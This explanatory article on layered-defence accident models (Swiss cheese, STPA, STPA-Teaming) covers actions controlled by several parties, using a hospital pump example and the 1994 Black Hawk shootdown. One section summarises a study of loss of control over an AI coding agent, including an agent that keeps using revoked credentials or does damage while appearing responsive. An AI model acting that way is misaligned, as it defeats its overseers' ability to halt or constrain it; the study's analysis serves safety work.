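# Layered-defence accident models when several parties control one action

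## Reason's Swiss cheese model and the arithmetic of layers

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the Swiss cheese model from the late 1980s onwards to explain accidents in systems that have several defences, such as hospitals, airlines and nuclear power stations. Each defence is a slice of cheese, each weakness in it is a hole, and harm follows when the holes in all the slices line up and a hazard passes through. Reason's examples mostly concern defences that a single organisation runs, and the case is harder when different organisations supply them.

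In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital gives patients a strong painkiller through electronic pumps. A software firm sells the hospital a tool that proposes a rate for each pump, using an AI model that a third company trains and hosts. One evening the tool proposes a new rate for one patient, a nurse presses "confirm", and the pump speeds up. The model company can release an update that may alter what the tool proposes, the software firm sets the highest rate the tool will pass, and the nurse can refuse the proposed rate. Each of them could say, with some justification, that one of the others owned the action.

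A *party* to an action is an organisation, person or automated system that can cause, change or stop it. The model company and the software firm are *vendors*, organisations that supply a model, tool, test environment or service that another organisation relies on. The hospital is the *operator*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Under *shared control*, two or more parties can each affect whether or how one action happens. Each party to the pump's new rate also holds a *layer*, one defence between a hazard and harm. The model flags implausible doses, the tool has its upper limit, and the nurse checks the rate against the chart.

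### From planes to cheese

Reason studied everyday slips before he studied accidents. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, retell his story of making tea while a cat howled for its food, and spooning the cat food into the teapot. As disasters such as Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl followed in the 1980s, accident reports began to cover the organisation as well as the person at the controls. In 1987 Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched a first version of the model on a paper napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, based on the nuclear industry's practice of placing one safeguard behind another, and Reason added the holes.

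Reason's 1990 version of the model, in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, did not use the cheese image. It had five planes, representing the parts of any productive system: senior decision makers, line managers, preconditions such as sound equipment and skilled staff, the productive work itself, and defences. The effects of a bad decision change form from one plane to the next. For example, a budget cut made by a hospital's board may leave a ward short of staff, and a tired nurse may then make a slip.

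Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An *active failure* is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the system, with immediate effect, as when the nurse confirms ten times the right rate. A *latent condition* is a weakness that design, management or regulation created earlier and that goes unnoticed until something exposes it. For example, someone at the software firm may have entered the wrong concentration for one drug months ago. In 1990 Reason called these weaknesses "latent failures". He later changed the term on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being an error.

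Reason supported his emphasis on latent conditions with figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had analysed 180 event reports from 1983 and 1984. The institute counted 387 root causes and attributed 52% of them to human performance and 33% to design. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That estimate seems less reliable than the other figures. It matches a single sub-category, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human-performance causes. If Reason derived it that way, he left out cases classed as lack of training or miscommunication in which an operator may also have acted wrongly. The data still support his emphasis on latent conditions, though perhaps less strongly than the 8% figure suggests.

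Reason compared latent conditions to pathogens that live in a body and cause disease only in combination with something else. The more senior people are, the more latent conditions they can create. Managers can look for these conditions before an accident, but nobody can foresee all the local events that might trigger one. Reason called the comparison "far from being a workable theory" and said that it would fail if investigators could find latent conditions only after an accident.

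Reason's 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* has two diagrams of the model, which Hopkins (2023) compares in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*. The familiar one shows only the slices, with some holes labelled as active failures and others as latent conditions. The fuller one adds a triangle underneath, which traces unsafe acts back through the local workplace to the organisation, and a separate path that runs directly from the organisation to the defences. Hopkins illustrates the direct path with the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, where no unsafe act by either crew contributed to the loss.

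Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, came up with the cheese image. Larouzee and Le Coze date the model's birth to Reason's (2000) article *Human error* in the *British Medical Journal*, although Reason (1998) had already printed a "Swiss cheese" figure in *Achieving a safe culture*. The 2000 version is the one critics have argued with, and it is the simplest. Its drawing omits the managers and preconditions shown in earlier versions, makes every slice a defence, and does not distinguish the two kinds of hole, although the text still explains both.

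The holes in Reason's model open, close and shift, unlike those in real cheese. An active failure may open a hole for the few seconds that the nurse looks away, while a latent condition can keep one open for years. The wrong concentration in the drug table harms nobody until a patient needs that drug on an evening when the ward is too busy for a proper check. Holes in one slice can also help open holes in another. Reason wrote in 2000 that latent conditions produce time pressure, fatigue and understaffing, which make slips more likely, and also produce lasting defects such as alarms that nobody trusts. One manager's decision can therefore weaken several slices.

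Reason wanted the model to shift attention from the person who slipped to the conditions that made the slip likely and let it get past the defences. In a 2006 remark quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, he conceded that no crucial experiment could refute the model and said he had never intended it as a scientific model on that level.

Some users still used the model as a template. In *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) complained that transport investigators had begun a "tenacious and dogmatic search for latent conditions", and warned that it could become a witch-hunt when ordinary human error was the main factor. Reason had already wondered in his 1997 book whether attention had shifted too far towards remote causes.

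### Multiplying the layers

The picture also invites a sum. Suppose that each of the three checks on the pump misses 1 wrong dose in 10. Out of 1,000 wrong doses the model lets 100 through, the tool's limit lets through 10 of those, and the nurse misses one:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The three miss rates can be multiplied only if the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance that the next will miss too. The nurse's miss rate must therefore still be one in ten for the wrong doses that have already got past the model and the tool, and those may be the doses that look right to everybody.

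A *common-cause failure* occurs when several layers fail because of a fault in one source they share. In the hospital, if the model, the tool and the nurse's chart all take the drug concentration from the same table, one wrong entry defeats all three checks.

The beta-factor is a simple way to put this into the sum. It is the share of each layer's failures that have a common cause. Say the share is 10%. Each layer still misses 1 hazard in 10 overall, but that rate of 0.1 now has two parts: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 from the common cause and 0.09 from causes of the layer's own. All three layers miss together either when the common cause strikes or when three separate misses coincide:

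0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.000729 = 0.010729, or about 1 in 93.

So with a 10% share, the risk that the whole stack fails is almost eleven times what the first calculation gave, although no single layer has changed. The separate misses now add little to that risk. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which extra layers do not reduce.

| Layers, each missing 1 hazard in 10 | Joint miss rate if all misses are independent | Joint miss rate if 10% of misses have a common cause |
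|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

The hospital cannot get the joint rate below 1 in 100 by adding layers if the common cause reaches all of them. Reducing the shared portion lowers the rate far more. With three layers, a 5% share gives a joint rate of about 1 in 171, and a 1% share gives about 1 in 508. A second drug table from a different source might therefore help more than a fourth check.

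These figures are calculated from invented inputs. They assume that all layers have the same miss rate, that the rates stay constant from day to day, and that a common cause defeats all layers at once, whereas a real one may defeat only two of the three. Adding the two kinds of failure slightly double-counts cases in which both occur, but the effect is negligible at these values. The 10% was not measured, and only data can show how often AI models from different vendors make the same mistake.

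Hopkins, who defends Reason, accepts that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest. He also attributes major accidents to the absence of barriers that were supposed to be in place, not to freak coincidence.

Reason argued in 1998 that the common cause was most likely culture. The defences of a complex system are so widely scattered, he argued, that only something equally widespread can weaken them all, and an organisation's attitude to safety is the most likely thing to do so. His oddest example is the Victorian Royal Navy. With no major war to fight, captains won promotion for gleaming ships, and crews filed and rubbed the armoured watertight doors until they were no longer watertight. The damage came from work the navy rewarded, rather than from anyone slipping or forgetting something.

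This argument applies less well to the pump. A bad culture at the software firm does not directly affect the nurse, so spreading the layers over three organisations might make them somewhat more independent. Shared components reduce that independence, and all three organisations share the drug table.

### Criticisms and replies

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose rival account treats accidents as failures of control, objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes the barriers are independent and treats the lining up of their holes as partly a matter of chance. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a classifier sorts cases into the right classes.) They list the Swiss cheese model among older accounts "in which failure is assumed to be random" and say that safety science has moved beyond it.

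This reading is unfair to Reason, who wrote in 2000 that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to fall into recurrent patterns. That sentence is about errors, however, not about how the holes align. His language about alignment does tend to suggest chance. He wrote that holes "momentarily line up", and in 1990 he called the probability that one isolated act gets through all the defences "vanishingly small". His 1998 argument about culture corrects this impression, but the drawing does not show that argument. Kroll and colleagues mention the model only in a parenthesis and do not argue the point.

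They do argue against the multiplication, and that argument is stronger. Engineers often multiply the failure probabilities of components, get a tiny product and then ignore the risk. But those probabilities may come from the components' own manufacturers, and they assume proper maintenance, which organisations tend to undervalue. For the hospital, the tool's figure of 1 in 10 would probably come from the software firm, which tested the tool on cases it chose.

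Kroll and colleagues also hold that accidents can happen when every component meets its specification. They cite a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States and used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less was spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were, although no part of it had broken. Its developers had explicitly worried about bias but did not see that the stand-in hid it. The choice of costs could count as a latent condition under Reason's definition, since the decision need not have looked like a mistake. But that label is easy to apply only in hindsight, and Reason himself said this failing would defeat the idea. Kroll and colleagues also class the filters and guardrails in AI products as component-level measures, so on their view adding another slice does not by itself make the system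 safer.

Critics also object to the arrow through the holes. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, classes the model as "complex linear". This means it improves on a simple chain of events but still runs in a straight line from causes to accident, with no feedback from effects to causes. Leveson goes further and calls it a new version of H. W. Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s, in which each falling piece knocks over the next.

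Hopkins distinguishes Reason's model from Heinrich's dominoes. In Heinrich's row, the fall of the first piece is *sufficient* to bring down the last, whereas each breach in Reason's stack is only *necessary* for the accident, since any one barrier would have prevented it by holding. A breach in one slice does not cause a breach in the next, and the next slice normally stops the hazard. Hopkins wrote this for a volume in Reason's honour and is not a neutral judge, but his reasoning on this point is sound.

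It does not answer Hollnagel's complaint. Suppose the nurse has learned that the tool's limit catches gross errors, and so checks less carefully. The tool has then changed the nurse's miss rate, which a stack of slices cannot show. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the model is systemic because it includes senior decision makers, and that a 1995 version had two-way arrows for feedback and described an accident as a loss of control over risks. That is true, and it shows that Reason saw the problem. But the 1995 diagram received almost no attention, so it is hardly a defence of the one people use. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, notes both the criticism of Reason's "static portrait" and the model's growing use.

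For some hazards, it is easy to say what counts as a hole. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an explanation from the US health agency that promotes patient safety, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a second check in the operating room. A missing signature is plainly a hole, but a hospital's hurry to get through its operating list is harder to classify. Critics have long said that the model offers no method for finding slices and holes in a real organisation.

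Larouzee and Le Coze think the model owes much of its success to its vagueness, because people with different training can use the same drawing. The evidence they cite only partly supports this. In a 2005 questionnaire, Perneger showed health professionals the picture without any text, and counted only those who had said they were comfortable with the model. They recognised a slice as a barrier, but only about half read the arrow as a path towards an accident, and 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. A drawing that people interpret so differently may be adequate for a talk about safety, but it is a poor basis for a contract between a hospital and a software firm over which holes each must close.

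### Owners, overseers and removers

The Swiss cheese diagram does not show who controls each slice. This mattered little in Reason's 1990 version, because senior decision makers stood behind all the other planes and could in principle give orders to the people in them. *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model*, a textbook chapter on the 1997 book, lists manufacturers and designers alongside managers as sources of latent conditions, so an outside vendor can create a hole in a slice. But the diagram does not represent a vendor that controls its own slice and keeps changing it after the sale.

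Reason did consider who is in charge. He admired organisations with unusually few accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, where people defer to rank when work is quiet and to expertise when it speeds up. He described how colleagues gather silently behind an air traffic controller who has too many aircraft on the screen and point to the dangerous ones. But those colleagues all work for one organisation, and he thought such arrangements depend on everyone understanding and sharing the same goals. The model company, the software firm and the hospital have no such shared understanding.

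None of the parties can see all the layers. Reason observed in 1998 that it is almost impossible for one person to understand a complex system fully, so no one person can be responsible for all its holes. Inside a single firm, the board can still send auditors into every department. But the hospital cannot inspect how the model company trains its model, the model company does not know how the ward is staffed, and the software firm may know neither.

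The owner of a slice may be able to remove it without anyone else's permission. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another even though they worked at the same plant. Here, the model company can retire its dose check in an update, the software firm can raise its limit because customers dislike the alerts, and the hospital can tell nurses to trust the tool. If each party assumes that the other two checks are independent and still in place, it will calculate that dropping its own leaves a joint miss rate of 1 in 100. That rate may look tolerable to all three, and if they all drop their checks, none will remain.

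## Accident theories for actions with several controllers

Reason's Swiss cheese model shows how several parties can together stop a wrong action, but not what one of them can do alone. In an *all-must-agree arrangement*, the action happens only if every party approves it, so each added party is another barrier to a wrong action. Adding parties to an *any-can-act arrangement* creates more ways for a wrong action to happen, because any one of them can trigger it.

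Suppose that three parties judge independently and that each is wrong 5% of the time, both when the action is wrong and when it is needed. If all must agree, a wrong action goes through only when all three err together:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

A needed action goes ahead only when all three are right, so the chance of blocking it is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.142625, or about 14.3%.

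If any one party can act alone, the two error rates are reversed. A wrong action happens 14.3% of the time, because one mistaken party is enough, and a needed action fails to happen only 0.0125% of the time.

| Who decides (each party wrong 5% of the time) | A wrong action goes through | A needed action does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 5% | 5% |
| Two parties, all must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |
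| Three parties, all must agree | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Two parties, any can act | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Three parties, any can act | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Three parties, majority vote | 0.725% | 0.725% |

The better arrangement depends on which mistake does more harm. Blocking a needed increase in a painkiller leaves a patient in pain for a while, but a tenfold overdose can kill, so it makes sense to require agreement before the rate goes up. Failing to stop the pump is more dangerous than stopping it needlessly, so a hospital should let anyone at the bedside stop it. A majority vote keeps both errors below 1%, and engineers use it in some reactor shutdown systems. But it needs three parties that answer the same question at the same moment, whereas the model company, the software firm and the nurse answer different questions, sometimes months apart.

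The pump's three parties are in both arrangements, because raising the rate requires all three of them but any one can remove a check. If each party independently has a 5% chance in a given year of dropping a check it should have kept, the chance that at least one check is dropped that year is 14.3%.

Shared errors affect the two arrangements differently. If 10% of each party's errors come from a common source, the share of wrong actions that get past three parties who must all agree rises about fortyfold, from 0.0125% to about 0.51%. When any one party can act alone, the figure for wrong actions falls slightly, to 13.3%, because the parties' mistakes coincide more often.

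### Pressure, complexity and coupling

The calculations treat the 5% rate as constant. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer, wanted to know what changes such a rate over the years. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he objected to studies that break work into a sequence of tasks and then look for the human error. He proposed modelling the forces that shape behaviour instead: the constraints on the work, the limits of acceptable performance, and people's own reasons for adapting to change.

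Those forces act on several levels, from legislators through managers and work planners to the people who operate the equipment. Rasmussen pictured the work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers steer away from economic failure and staff from excessive workload. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary, which people often cannot see until they have crossed it. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary by the training firm Psych Safety, adds his point that people never follow rules to the letter. An investigator who takes the rulebook as the standard will therefore nearly always find an "error".

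The argument is more worrying when several parties share the defences. Rasmussen noted that when one party weakens its defence, nothing visible happens, because the other defences still hold. How much a party can safely weaken its defence therefore depends on how much the others have already weakened theirs. The pump's parties face this problem because none of them can see all the others' checks.

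Rasmussen's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized in 1987 just after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. He traced the disaster to decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and how the ship was run. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to do their own part of the work economically, and none of them could see how the decisions would combine.

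Rasmussen's AcciMap is a diagram of the events and decisions that led to an accident. The analyst puts the physical events and the workers' actions at the bottom, company decisions above them, and regulators and government at the top, then draws arrows from causes to effects. Investigators have used it on the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia and on the SARS outbreak in Toronto. Unlike the Swiss cheese drawing, an AcciMap has room for an outside vendor or a regulator. But its arrows show who influenced the outcome, and a party can have great influence without any authority to stop the action.

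It is also mainly a tool for analysing accidents after they happen. Rasmussen and Svedung argued in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (2000) that hazards and the controls they require now change too often for managers to rely on lessons from past accidents.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, was more pessimistic. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, sorted industries by two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for catching a mistake. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) reproduces a chart from Perrow in which nuclear plants are complex and tightly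 coupled, dams are simple but tightly coupled, universities are complex but loosely coupled, and the post office is simple and loosely coupled.

Perrow held that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will have some accidents however well people run it, and in that sense the accidents are normal. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. The political scientist Scott Sagan later developed this point into an argument about redundancy. Perrow also saw a conflict over authority, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires central orders that everyone follows at once, and an organisation cannot easily provide both.

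Perrow's theory is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. Perrow also rates whole industries, while the risk in shared control may depend on one step. The pump is loosely coupled as long as it waits for a nurse to press "confirm". The same equipment becomes tightly coupled if the hospital lets the tool change rates by itself at night.

### Safety as a control problem

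Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from who controls what. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, distinguishes the theory from the two methods built on it. Analysts use CAST to look for inadequate control after an accident and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for it beforehand.

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that acts on some process. It issues *control actions*, such as an instruction to halve a pump's rate, and receives *feedback* about the result. From the feedback it forms a *process model*, a picture of the process's current state, which it uses to choose its next action. A *safety constraint* is a condition that the controllers must maintain. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their STPA handbook, give the example of aircraft that must stay a minimum distance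 apart. If airlines each chose their own routes and times, they would all want to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so air traffic control has authority over them and enforces the constraint. Controllers can have controllers of their own, up to the regulator and the legislature.

In this scheme an accident needs no broken part. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent and had to switch them off as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The engineers who specified the software had not mentioned that signal. The software took it for a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected, the software met its requirements, and the process model was wrong. (Investigators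 never recovered the craft, so this is the most probable account rather than an observed one.)

Another of their cases is closer to shared control. A car rental firm in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The state's ferries carry cars with their engines off, so the motion of the sea triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Both the device and the ferries were working, but nobody was in a position to notice the conflict because different organisations controlled them. Adding another protective layer would not have helped, since the device was itself a protective layer.

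An STPA analysis has four steps. For the pump they might go as follows:

1. The analyst names the losses to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazardous states that lead to them, such as a rate far above the prescribed one. This step also fixes the boundary of the system.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, with the model company, the software firm, the nurse and the pump, and marks every control action and every line of feedback.
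3. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe. It may be unsafe to give it (the nurse confirms ten times the right rate), not to give it (nobody stops the pump when the patient's breathing slows), to give it at the wrong time (the firm corrects the drug table a day after the ward switches to a new concentration), or to continue it for too long or too short a time (an extra dose runs on past its limit).
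4. The analyst looks for *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could come about, or how a correct action could fail to take effect. The nurse may have an outdated chart, or the stop command may never reach the pump.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This is a strong claim from the two people most closely associated with the method, and the comparisons they cite include talks at MIT's own workshops on it. Their explanation of why the older methods miss causes is easier to assess. Those methods examine each component separately and then combine the results. This works only if the components behave the same alone as together and do not influence one another through feedback, and neither condition holds in the ferry case.

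### Gaps and overlaps

Leveson took her treatment of several controllers from Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist who had observed that accidents often occur where two controllers' responsibilities meet. In *boundary areas*, people are unsure who is in charge, so nobody takes a necessary action. In *overlap areas*, two controllers act on the same process and their separate decisions may conflict. Leplat's example of a boundary area was a steelworks with frequent accidents at the boundary between its blast furnace and transport departments. A signal showing transport workers the state of the furnace had stopped working, and each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

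Jean-Marie Faverge, who worked on similar problems, suggested that such trouble grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. The steelworks had a manager who could order the repair. The nurse and the model company have no common manager, so by Faverge's reasoning we should expect worse trouble at their boundary.

Ordinary STPA can record that two controllers share a process but gives the analyst little help in working through the consequences. Kopeikin and colleagues acknowledge that STAMP does not fully define the more complex ways controllers work together. To supply the missing terms, their 2023 paper describes seven aspects of how controllers relate, including whether they cooperate or have mixed motives, and whether somebody designed them together or they first "meet in the field". It also names nine things that teams do, such as sharing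 authority, handing it over, and checking that everyone understands the situation the same way. They then classified 101 interactions between controllers from the aerospace literature. Designs not yet in service showed more of these nine activities than systems already flying, though the sample does not represent aerospace as a whole. The pump is an awkward case for this classification because its parties have mixed motives and nobody designed them as a team.

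Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), turned the framework into a method called STPA-Teaming. The method's main change to STPA is in the third step, where the analyst asks not only whether one controller's action is unsafe but also which combinations of actions by several controllers are unsafe.

An example with two parties and one action shows the difference. Suppose a patient should receive 2 ml an hour, but the pump is delivering 4 ml. The nurse can halve the rate at the bedside, and a technician at the software firm can halve it remotely.

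| | Technician halves the rate | Technician leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse halves the rate** | 1 ml an hour: too little pain relief | 2 ml an hour: correct |
| **Nurse leaves it alone** | 2 ml an hour: correct | 4 ml an hour: the overdose continues |

An analyst who examines the nurse alone would write that halving the rate is safe and leaving it is unsafe. The table shows that either choice can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the technician does. The result also depends on the context. If the pump had been delivering 2 ml all along, the only safe combination would be for neither to change the rate.

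STPA-Teaming identifies four problems of authority, all of which can occur with the pump. An *authority gap* is a situation that no party controls, often because each believes that another does. The overdose continues if the nurse thinks the firm is watching the rates and the firm thinks the nurse is. In an *authority overlap*, two parties can give instructions about the same action, and the instructions may conflict, so that two corrections that are sensible separately produce a wrong one together. An *authority transfer* hands control from one party to another, and may cause trouble if the technician takes over before the nurse has given up control, or long after. An *authority mismatch* is a difference between the authority a party is thought to have and the authority it has or can exercise. For example, the ward may believe that the technician can change the rate when, since the last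 update, the firm can only view it.

The number of combinations grows quickly as controllers and actions are added. With two controllers and two possible actions, Kopeikin and colleagues list 16 patterns of who does what, because each controller may or may not take each action. They add eight possible orderings, such as one controller starting an action before the other has finished. Three controllers give 64 patterns with two actions and 4,096 with four. Kopeikin therefore wrote an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and generates part of the list. An analyst must still decide in which contexts each combination is dangerous.

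A smaller example in the slides comes from Johnson, Kopeikin and Leveson's earlier STPA study of a drone fleet. Software proposes a plan for the fleet and a human operator approves it. The operator may approve a plan too late, when it no longer suits the mission, because the software keeps revising the plan and each revision restarts the operator's review. The study found this scenario with ordinary STPA, so the older method can identify interactions between controllers, but it depends more on the analyst to think of them.

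For the thesis, Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that analysts had examined before. He reports that it found causal factors the past analysis had missed, using a step that searches specifically for flaws in how the controllers work together. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because a second analysis of the same system will often find something new whatever method it uses, and Kopeikin had designed the method himself. A fairer comparison would give two independent teams equal time, one with each method. In another 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop applied STPA-Teaming to aircraft that must keep narrow laser beams pointed at one another in flight. She too found flaws in coordination, along with failures of single parts. Leveson supervised both theses, so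 the evidence so far comes from one research group.

### An AI coding agent with two stop buttons

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed the company from public documents, so their findings are not claims about any real developer.

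Their control structure has three controllers: the software engineer, a safety and security oversight team, and the agent, which acts on the company's code. They identified seven control actions and derived 22 unsafe ones from them. Either the engineer or the oversight team can kill a running copy of the agent, so stopping it is an any-can-act arrangement. This is the sensible choice by the arithmetic above, as long as the two do not rely on each other.

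One of the paper's loss scenarios is diffusion of responsibility, in which a controller assumes that another will detect or handle the problem and so watches less closely. The paper links it to an oversight team that fails to kill an agent with dangerous outputs, and to an engineer who fails to correct an agent that is not doing its task. But the table of unsafe actions treats each controller separately. It lists the engineer's failure to kill the agent only for an agent that has stopped responding, and the oversight team's failure only for an agent whose output is dangerous. Neither entry may cover an agent that still answers politely while it does damage. A two-by-two table like those used in STPA-Teaming would have shown this possible gap directly.

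Other scenarios also involve problems of authority. A controller may withdraw one of the agent's permissions while the agent keeps using a login credential issued before the change, so the controller has less real authority than formal authority. A stop command may also have to pass through another controller, who delays it or does not comply.

Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA. With STECA, which checks a plan for missing controllers and feedback, they found that published safety frameworks name someone who can widen an AI model's internal use before a full audit but nobody who can narrow it. They note that such a person may exist without being publicly named. Hollnagel's FRAM traces how normal variation in everyday work can add up to an accident. Their FRAM analysis suggested that a company may gradually loosen its permissions, review rules and alert thresholds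 together, because the same pressure for output acts on all of them. Rasmussen described the same drift, but here there is the added danger that one set of policies governs every check.

### Costs and objections

These analyses take skilled people a long time. The paper's analysis of the AI company included only three deliberately simplified controllers, yet the first pass produced about 250 loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues found these too detailed to work with and condensed them into 35 general types. They used one copy of a language model to generate the scenarios and another to group them, and warn that this may skew which scenarios people consider. Adding combinations of controllers would lengthen the list again.

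STPA attaches no probabilities to the scenarios it finds. Carlucci and colleagues defend this for loss of control because there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and invented figures would look more solid than they are. That seems right, and it avoids the misleading products that Kroll and colleagues criticise. But a hospital that can fix only two of 35 scenarios still needs some way to choose. STPA can identify both a wrong dose that goes through and a needed dose that someone blocks, but it can't show that one arrangement of the same three parties makes the first outcome about a thousand times as likely as another does, which a rough calculation can do.

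Results also vary with the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other people working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection rather than to remove them. This defence is reasonable for choices a reader can check and correct, but less so for the choice of boundary, because a reader may not notice what an analysis has left out.

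Carlucci and colleagues set the boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation, so their study leaves out customers who run the agent and cloud companies that host it. They had practical reasons, but the choice also follows from STPA's usual rule that the system is whatever its stakeholders have some control over and everything else is environment. When several organisations share control of an action, each can apply this rule correctly and still leave out the others' decisions. In its analysis, the hospital treats a model update as part of the environment, like a power cut, and the model company treats the ward's staffing the same way.

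In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat raise a related objection, based on their work on fleets of autonomous vehicles. They consider STPA essentially suited to static, single systems and ill-equipped to handle behaviour that emerges when separate systems work together. STPA-Teaming partly answers this by letting the analyst follow changes in authority and team membership. But the analyst first needs a description of every controller and what it can do. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observed that the leading AI companies did not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards, even within their own organisations. For the pump, the analyst would have to collect descriptions of the controllers from three organisations, none of which can compel the others to supply them.

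## The 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) radar aircraft was responsible for tracking aircraft in the area and had been in radio contact with both flights. Unlike the three parties to the pump, the Army and Air Force units had a common superior who could order them to coordinate, but they still lost track of each other.

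The flights were part of Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect Kurdish refugees after the Gulf War. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. Each day, F-15s searched this no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before other coalition aircraft entered. The Black Hawks carried supplies and officials to the Kurdish area.

### The shootdown

Leveson, Allen and Storey (2002), in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct the sequence of events. The helicopters checked in with the AWACS crew and landed at Zakhu, the Army's forward headquarters near the edge of the zone. Half an hour later they reported that they were leaving for Irbil, much deeper inside the zone. The F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters had, just as the helicopters flew in among the mountains and their radar returns faded. The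 AWACS computer kept moving their track at its last known speed, but no longer displayed the letter H that marked it as a helicopter.

Two minutes after entering the no-fly zone, the lead F-15 pilot detected a low, slow-moving aircraft on his radar. He queried it electronically in two modes, getting no friendly response in the first and one lasting about a second in the second. He reported the contact to the AWACS crew twice. They first replied that they had no radar contact there, then that they did, but nobody mentioned friendly helicopters.

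Each F-15 pilot then made a single pass to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot thought he saw Hinds, a Russian helicopter that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", but later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. At about the same time, the lead pilot told the AWACS that he was attacking, and each pilot fired one missile.

*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that the AWACS began receiving friendly identification signals from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown. The signals came on and off at first, then for two minutes without a break. Only in the last two minutes were the aircraft too close together on the screens to tell apart. The controllers therefore had several minutes in which they could have given a warning.

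### Seven layers and their owners

An air component ran the coalition's flights, while a separate Army centre planned the helicopters' trips. Both reported to the task force commander.

| Layer | Owner | How the error got through |
|---|---|---|
| Daily tasking order | Air component, with schedules from the Army | It listed the helicopters "as required", without times |
| Fighter sweep before others enter | Air component | The helicopters had an exception that the F-15 pilots did not know about |
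| Electronic identification | Air component set the codes, and each crew used its own equipment | The helicopters sent the wrong code in one mode, and the F-15s got no lasting answer in another |
| Radio | Each service equipped its own aircraft | The two flights were on different frequencies and had incompatible radios |
| Radar control | AWACS crew | No controller warned the F-15 pilots |
| Visual identification | F-15 pilots and those who trained them | Each pilot made one fast pass |
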